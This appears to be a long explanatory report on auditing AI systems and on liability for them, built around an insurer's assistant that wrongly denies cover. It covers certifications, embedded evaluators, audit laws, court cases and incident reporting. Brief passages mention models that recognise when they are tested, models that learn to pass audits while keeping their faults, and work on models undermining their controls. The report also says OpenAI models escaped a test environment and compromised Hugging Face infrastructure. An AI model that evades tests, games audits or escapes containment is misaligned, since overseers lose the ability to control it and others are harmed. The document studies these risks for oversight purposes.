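Access to the model's internals would add little in this case, because the model answered from the page it received. Internals matter more for other claims, such as Diakopoulos's example of whether someone could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is easier to test with the weights. An auditor could also look in the model's activations for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. But nobody can work out the rate of wrong denials from the weights alone, so an auditor with full access still has to ask the assistant questions or sample its conversations.

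### What do three common documents attest?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certification body examined an organisation's system for managing AI and found that it met the standard's requirements. The organisation needs a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, objectives that it sets itself, internal audits and a way to correct problems. An insurer's certificate might cover its fraud-detection software but not its benefits assistant. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

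A SOC 2 report covers controls that the company's managers describe. In a Type 1 report, the accounting firm gives an opinion only on the controls' design as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months. The opinion can be favourable even if some individual tests failed, so the employer should read the list of exceptions. The report may leave out the AI provider's controls.

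The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security and governance controls for AI. An assessor who uses it attests that the chosen controls exist and, if the assessor tested them, that they work as described. A company may assess itself, so the reader needs to know who did the assessment.

AIS-10, which covers checks on outputs, is the control most relevant to wrong denials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) directs an auditor to confirm that the company has a policy and working mechanisms for these checks, red-teams regularly and keeps its metrics up to date. The control's wording includes "failure patterns and unwanted behaviour", which could cover a wrong denial, but the guidance for AIS-10 focuses on insecure and adversarial outputs and sets no maximum failure rate.

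The three documents are also less independent than they look. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors of model developers to obtain any existing SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports. An employer that counts three clean documents from the provider as three separate checks may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

Suppose the assistant makes 30 wrong denials a month, against a limit of 20. Ten are among the 500 most suspicious denials, all of which staff read. The other 20 are among the remaining 9,500, of which staff read 1,500. There is about a 15 per cent chance that staff find no more than one of those 20. They would then estimate 16 or fewer wrong denials in total, and the assistant would appear to be within the limit.

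| Document | What the auditor sees at the insurer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A risk assessment, a limit of 20, a monthly estimate of 16 and minutes of the meeting that reviewed it | Conforms |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report on security | Access limits and change approvals that worked all year | Favourable opinion |
| AI Controls Matrix assessment | An output policy, a filter, a red-team report and metrics | Control in place |

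Each result is correct, but the assistant still exceeds its limit by 50%. Even if the next month's sample gave an estimate of 40, the insurer could keep its certificate by recording the problem and starting to correct it.

An auditor who tested the failure rate directly could support a narrower statement:

> Between 2 and 13 November 2026, the auditor put 6,000 questions to the benefits assistant through the members' app. The auditor drew them at random from questions that members had asked in the previous 90 days about treatment their plans cover. The annex lists the versions of the model, instructions, policy documents and filter. Claims specialists who had not worked on the assistant marked the replies and found no wrong denials. With 95 per cent confidence, the assistant in this configuration wrongly denies cover in reply to no more than 0.05 per cent of such questions. The auditor did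 not test longer conversations and gives no opinion on later configurations.

That rate corresponds to the insurer's limit of 20 wrong denials a month, so this result would support the insurer's claim. An assistant that made 30 a month would have about a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the specialists found even one wrong denial, the auditor could not state that the assistant met the limit.

### Internal audit at AI companies

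The insurer also depends on the provider's internal controls, which the insurer's own auditors cannot inspect. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how companies that train the most capable models could check their own controls in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Outside evaluators have mostly tested particular capabilities and safeguards, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks such a company's risk management as a whole. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make a board or similar body responsible for such assurance, but lets them decide who does the work.

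Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels.

| Level | Example of a question | How fast the result goes out of date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters block harmful answers under attack? | Fast | Needs scarce specialists and can delay releases |
| System | Would staff notice misuse and stop it? | Moderately fast | Does not show how often the model fails |
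| Governance | Did the right people approve the launch? | Slowly | Good rules on paper can hide failing controls |

Their example of the last weakness is Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not fixed known security flaws. An auditor who read only the documents could have missed this.

They favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive material, such as model weights, could then stay with employees, although staff should not audit controls they recently helped design. They treat a yearly audit as the baseline, but major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between audits. They therefore suggest more frequent audits for the riskiest areas, quick reviews of six to eight weeks after an unexpected problem, and continuous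 automated checks.

The paper compares designs but tests none of them, and its ratings of cost and independence are judgements. Its argument about access is its most convincing part because it follows from what auditors have to show. To judge whether a control worked in practice, an auditor needs incident records, interviews or logs as well as policies. If a company withholds technical evidence, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

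A developer can give an auditor partial access. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, used only documents to review OpenAI's method for testing another model. From these, METR could judge whether the method was sound but couldn't confirm the test results.

### Outside evaluators with desks at AI companies

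In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements. Outside testers had often seen only the finished model shortly before release, when it may already have caused harm while the company used it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

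Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

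On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees this kind of access. They have company equipment and desks, can use internal tools, and will publish their risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require narrow redactions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the incentive to please a paying client, but METR still depends on the company's permission to stay.

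METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, which appears broader than the terms it had announced. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose this and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader therefore knows what METR concluded and how much evidence is missing, but cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

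These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can make a report much less useful. If new models come out every 110 days, a 60-day delay would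 take up more than half the time before the next model replaces the one assessed.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports one of the better terms, which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then judge whether a finding of "no problem" came from a broad search or a narrow one.

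The published projects concern deception, loss of control and the pace of AI research, so a favourable report from any of them would provide no evidence about the benefits assistant's wrong denials.

### Compulsory audits

A company can end an audit it agreed to voluntarily, so some legislators have made audits compulsory. Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

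Nobody can yet measure how well these audits work, but that will depend largely on the criteria they use. An audit that checked only whether a developer followed its own safety framework would have the same weakness as California's law. SB 315 also makes the developer responsible for the audit, so the insurer would still have to arrange its own audit of the assistant.

New York City has more experience. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

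impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, although it might break other laws against discrimination. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

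Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and an employer can decide that its software does not "substantially" help with decisions. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a missing report or notice breaks the law.

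The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her has no reason to complain, and neither does a member who believes a wrong denial. The Comptroller's auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

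Auditors may also have little incentive to be more independent than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) makes this criticism of Local Law 144 and warns of "audit-washing", in which a superficial audit distracts from, or even excuses, the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Can a weak audit do harm?

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to auditing AI can be actively harmful, for several reasons. A fixed standard soon goes out of date but can still reassure people. A numerical limit puts pressure on companies to get as close to it as they can. If developers repeatedly test a model against the same simple audit, the model may learn to pass while its faults remain. An audit that the developer controls can become a step in product development, in which the company patches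 each failure without anyone outside learning of it.

Manheim and colleagues propose an independent board, with companies, auditors, regulators and the public taking part, that would keep audit standards up to date. Auditors would examine a company's processes and safety culture as well as its models. They would also report any failures they found, even if the company had since fixed them. Manheim and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but want those agreements to be public.

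*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 review of audits that cover whole AI systems, found that more than half of the documents it examined did not specify the auditor's role. Over two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, and the reviewers concluded that the audits looked more like evaluations than formal audits.

There is less evidence that weak audits cause harm. Manheim and colleagues rely mostly on comparisons with industries such as aviation, nuclear power and accounting. New York's law has produced few visible audits, but that does not show that a misleading audit left anyone worse off. Accounting is also a weaker precedent for a standards board than it first appears. The United States had an independent accounting standards board from 1973, yet Enron's auditor approved years of misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded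 by creating a separate body, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors of listed companies and punish bad work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar body for AI, which could accredit and fine auditors. The body might check an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. But the paper doesn't recommend waiting for that body. Until formal requirements exist, customers, investors and insurers could push companies to follow voluntary standards. The paper therefore disagrees with Manheim and colleagues mainly about what should happen before the body is set up.

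It makes sense to start auditing now, because a board would need examples of audits before it could write sensible rules. It could then require practices such as METR's list of redactions. A numerical limit does create pressure, but an insurer with no limit would have even less reason to reduce wrong denials from 30 a month to 20.

An imperfect audit is most likely to do harm when it replaces something better. If the insurer obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and then stopped reading a monthly sample of conversations, members would probably be worse off. The narrower statement is less risky because it gives an employer little reason to assume the auditor tested more than it did. It would still mislead if the insurer had failed a first audit and shown the employer only the second result, so the auditor should report both results.

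## Who is responsible when an output causes harm?

An audit can show that the benefits assistant wrongly denies cover too often, but it doesn't settle who must compensate the member or fix the fault. In the example so far, the insurer built the assistant itself. Many companies buy theirs, so suppose instead that a software firm built it on the AI company's model. Four parties then influence each reply.

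| Party | What it controls | What it can see | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Weights, servers, its own filters | Faults that affect many customers, but not the insurer's policies | Document the model for companies that build on it; manage systemic risk if the model qualifies |
| Software firm | Document search, hidden instructions, output filter | The application's logs, if the insurer shares them | Its contract; a provider's duties if it sells the system under its own name |
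| Insurer | The choice of use, the policy documents, the staff | Members' conversations and claims, but not the weights | Data protection, insurance and consumer law |
| Member | Her question and what she does with the answer | Only the reply | None under the AI Act |

The last row follows from how the AI Act assigns roles. *Actors*, an overview by the Austrian regulator RTR, lists six kinds of actor, including providers and deployers, and notes that users and affected persons are not among them.

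The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that a business may be both provider and deployer of the same system. The insurer is both when it builds the assistant and runs it under its own name, while the AI company is the provider of the model only.

The GDPR instead divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller of its members' conversations, and the AI company is normally its processor. If the AI company used the conversations to train its own models, it would become a controller for that purpose. The accuracy principle binds controllers, so the insurer is responsible for a false statement about a logged-in member even if the AI company's model produced it.

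### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*, official online text).

Suppose the insurer licenses a general office chatbot and uses it to set health insurance premiums from applicants' medical answers. The chatbot's maker never intended this use, so the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The maker is no longer considered the provider of this system, but it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

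The original provider does not have this duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The insurer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them. A separate paragraph, which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information, access and assistance. The European Union's 2026 amendments made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines. Article 25 is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so it applies to a premium-setting system from December 2027.

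### Answering for a model that someone else controls

The insurer can fix the assistant's search if it misses a page, but if the model misreads the exception on the right page, the insurer can only work around the fault, for example with a stricter filter or new instructions. Only the AI company can retrain the model, inspect its activations or find out whether other customers have reported the same error. The insurer may not even learn that the model has changed.

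It seems fair that the member can claim from the insurer, which can then try to recover the money from its supplier. The insurer chose to let a chatbot explain the policy and benefits from that choice, and the member cannot be expected to work out which company's component failed. The AI company is best placed to fix the model, but it has never read the policy. The insurer may not recover the full amount, because suppliers often cap their liability in standard terms.

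### A chatbot's promise about a refund

The best-known decision on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36. The airline then refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

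Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, although people often attribute it to the airline.

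The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, like any other page, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and had lost money. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

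The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so a company that did produce its terms might defend itself more successfully. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary on Barry Sookman's blog, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit the benefits assistant closely, because members also ask a company about its own rules.

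Damages of this size give a company little reason to improve. If all 240 members who received a wrong denial in a year won the same amount, the insurer would pay about $156,000, or about $3,100 if only one in 50 claimed. Moffatt also had a screenshot and two tickets, which is unusually good evidence, whereas a member who goes without treatment has no receipt to show.

### Cases against the companies that make chatbots

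In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could make mistakes, and the journalist soon learned that the accusation was false. The judge also found that Walters had not proved negligence or any damage.

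The two cases were decided under different laws in different countries, but their facts also explain much of the difference in outcome. Moffatt believed the answer he received and spent money because of it, while the journalist did not believe his. A general warning about mistakes would probably protect the insurer less than it protected OpenAI, because a member can reasonably expect an insurer to know its own policy.

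A third case ended without any finding about the chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the product's design had contributed to his death. She also sued Google, partly for allegedly supplying a component. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The case shows only that a claim against a component supplier can survive an early challenge.

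The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss, so a member who paid for her own physiotherapy and recovered well could not claim under it.

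### Roles inside the insurer

Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the largest models should divide responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to apply this division. The code does not bind the insurer, but the division also works for a deployer.

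| Role | Who | What they do | What they should not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims | Accepts the residual risk and answers for the result | Mark the assistant's tests |
| Operating staff | Claims specialists and engineers | Read samples, maintain the system, stop it if necessary | Restart it alone after a serious error |
| Independent risk function | Chief risk officer's team | Challenges the limit and the estimates; can block a launch | Report to the head of claims |
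| Internal audit | Audit department | Checks whether everyone else did their work | Design controls that it will later audit |
| Board | Directors | Sets how much harm the company will tolerate; provides the resources | Rely only on the owner's reports |

Each use needs its own owner. If the insurer launched the version that quotes premiums, the head of underwriting should own it, because the head of claims would know little about pricing. A committee is a poor owner because each member can assume that another is watching the numbers.

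### Who may switch it off?

Any supervisor or engineer on duty should be able to stop the assistant without asking permission. Suppose a fault makes it wrongly deny cover in one of every 100 conversations, starting on Friday at 6 p.m. At about 274 conversations an hour, members would receive roughly 170 wrong denials before the head of claims arrived on Monday at 9 a.m. Stopping the assistant unnecessarily for an hour would send about 274 people to the telephone or a web page. The insurer should therefore never punish an employee for stopping it in good faith.

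Restarting the assistant should be harder than stopping it. After a serious error, the head of claims and the chief risk officer should both have to approve the restart in writing. Staff also need a partial stop that keeps the assistant running but sends every denial to a person, because people hesitate to use a switch that cuts off all members. Stopping the version that makes payments also requires cancelling the agent's credentials.

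The AI company can also suspend its service, perhaps without warning. The fixed text for urgent questions has to keep working in either case.

### Contract terms

A contract can give the insurer some of the information and control that it lacks.

| Term | What the insurer could ask for | Use after a wrong denial |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 90 days before a model is withdrawn; a week before changes to filters or default settings | Staff can test a change before members meet it |
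| Fallback | The right to return to the previous version for 60 days | The insurer can undo a bad update |
| Access to logs | The exact model version and server set-up for any request number | Engineers can tell whether a server fault played a part |
| Incident cooperation | A named contact who answers within 24 hours, keeps evidence and discloses similar reports | The insurer doesn't spend a week searching its own software for someone else's fault |
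| Audit rights | Permission for an independent auditor to test the service and see supporting evidence | The auditor can check the supplier's explanation |
| Liability | A share of the compensation when the supplier's fault caused the harm | The insurer can pay the member first and settle the rest later |

The GDPR already requires a contract with a processor to allow audits. But that right covers the handling of personal data, so the insurer could check whether the AI company deletes conversations on time, but not how often the model misreads a clause. The insurer could also copy the list of documentation, known failure modes and technical access from Article 25 of the AI Act into its contract, even though the assistant is probably not high-risk.

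A large AI company may refuse to negotiate with a single insurer. Facchini found no public contract that guaranteed a stable model. If the company refuses, the insurer has to choose another supplier or record each missing term in its risk register, with the name of the person who accepted the risk.

### One serious error, from detection to reassessment

On 12 November 2026 the chatbot tells the member that her plan excludes physiotherapy after knee surgery. She goes without it, and the joint stiffens. She now needs a second procedure, so on 2 February 2027 her surgeon's office phones to ask why the insurer refused the physiotherapy. The call handler finds no refused claim, asks where the refusal came from, and learns that it came from the chatbot.

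Within the hour, the supervisor on duty sends every denial to staff for review. Engineers suspend automatic deletion, because the 90-day rule would have erased the member's conversation in eight days. They copy the instructions, documents and filter settings before repairing anything. Article 73 of the AI Act forbids providers of high-risk systems from altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation before telling the authorities. The same caution makes sense here, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong.

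The log shows that the search returned page 31 but not page 32, which contains the exception. Engineers give the model both pages and ask the question 100 times, and it answers correctly every time. The search is therefore the main cause, and the insurer can fix it alone. If the model had still answered incorrectly, the insurer would have needed the AI company's help.

The faulty version of the policy went live on 1 October. Staff search the log for every reply that used page 31 without page 32 and find 140, of which 23 are wrong denials. But the log goes back only to 4 November, because the insurer has deleted the entries for the previous 34 days. At the same rate, about nine more members received a wrong denial in that period. To find them, staff check the claims records and write to all 600 members who had knee or hip surgery that autumn and never claimed for physiotherapy.

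An employee phones each of the 23 members, because a second message from the chatbot might confuse them. The insurer confirms in writing that the plan covers the treatment, refunds those who paid for it themselves and extends the deadline for claims. It arranges the first member's procedure and compensates her without waiting to see whether she sues.

The head of claims reports the error to the risk function on the same day and to the board that week. The privacy officer concludes that the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a personal data breach doesn't apply, because a breach involves a failure of security and this was a false answer. If the assistant had shown the member another patient's letter, the deadline would probably have applied. Lawyers also check the insurance supervisor's rules and any promises to employers.

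Engineers change the search so that it always fetches the neighbouring pages. The risk register requires a full audit after any serious injury, so staff keep reviewing denials until the audit is complete. They add the 23 questions to the nightly tests but leave them out of the random sample because they would bias it. The insurer also amends its DPIA to keep denials for a year.

### Which incidents must companies report?

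Laws that require reports of AI incidents are recent. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since added their own. The European deadlines in the table come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
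|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A similar list |
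| Deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | Formally August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Does the knee injury count? | No, unless the assistant is high-risk | No | No |

Like the duty to monitor, Article 73 formally applies already, but a provider can probably plan for December 2027 or August 2028, when the high-risk rules start.

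The guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It had still not published the final version in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company should check for a newer text before relying on the draft.

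The draft interprets the duty broadly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that an indirect link between the system and the harm would be enough to trigger it. The Commission's example is a wrong medical analysis that causes harm only after a doctor acts on it. A member who goes without treatment because of a wrong answer is a comparable case. Malfunctions could include a significant drop in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

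Suppose the insurer learned of the same injury on 2 February 2028, and it involved a high-risk version launched that January. The insurer would have to report it by 17 February, or sooner if it had already established a likely causal link. It could send an incomplete report first. If a software firm were the provider, the deadline could still run from the day the insurer learned of the injury, so the insurer should tell the firm at once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* (2026) reports that Spain's AI regulator expects a deployer to notify the authorities itself if it cannot reach the provider. Late or missing reports can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

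If the AI company's model has systemic risk, the company also has a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These questions are not findings that either company broke the law.

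### Harm without an incident

Suppose a fault raises wrong denials from 20 to 200 a month, and each costs a member $400. Members lose $80,000 a month, or almost $1 million a year, but nobody is seriously injured. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover such losses. Even for a high-risk system, Article 73 of the EU AI Act would cover them only if the errors broke a law that protects fundamental rights, for example by falling mainly on disabled members. The EU AI Act's category of "widespread infringement" comes closest because it concerns collective harm across several countries, but it also requires a breach of EU law.

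Starting a deadline only when a company becomes aware of a problem also benefits companies that don't look for problems. If the insurer never reads a sample of conversations, the deadline may never start.

A periodic report of a company's measured failure rate and the method behind it would be more useful than a report for every wrong answer. If 500 companies each reported 20 errors a month, a regulator would receive 10,000 reports and could investigate few of them. However, under periodic reporting, companies that measured carefully would look worse than those that barely measured.

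The insurer can meanwhile write its own definition of an incident. It could open an incident whenever staff find five wrong denials with the same cause, or when the estimate for three months exceeds 60. If half of the 200 wrong denials were among the 500 most suspicious denials, which staff read in full, staff would find about 100 in the first monthly sample. The insurer would then start the same search for affected members as after the knee injury, although none of the three laws would require it.
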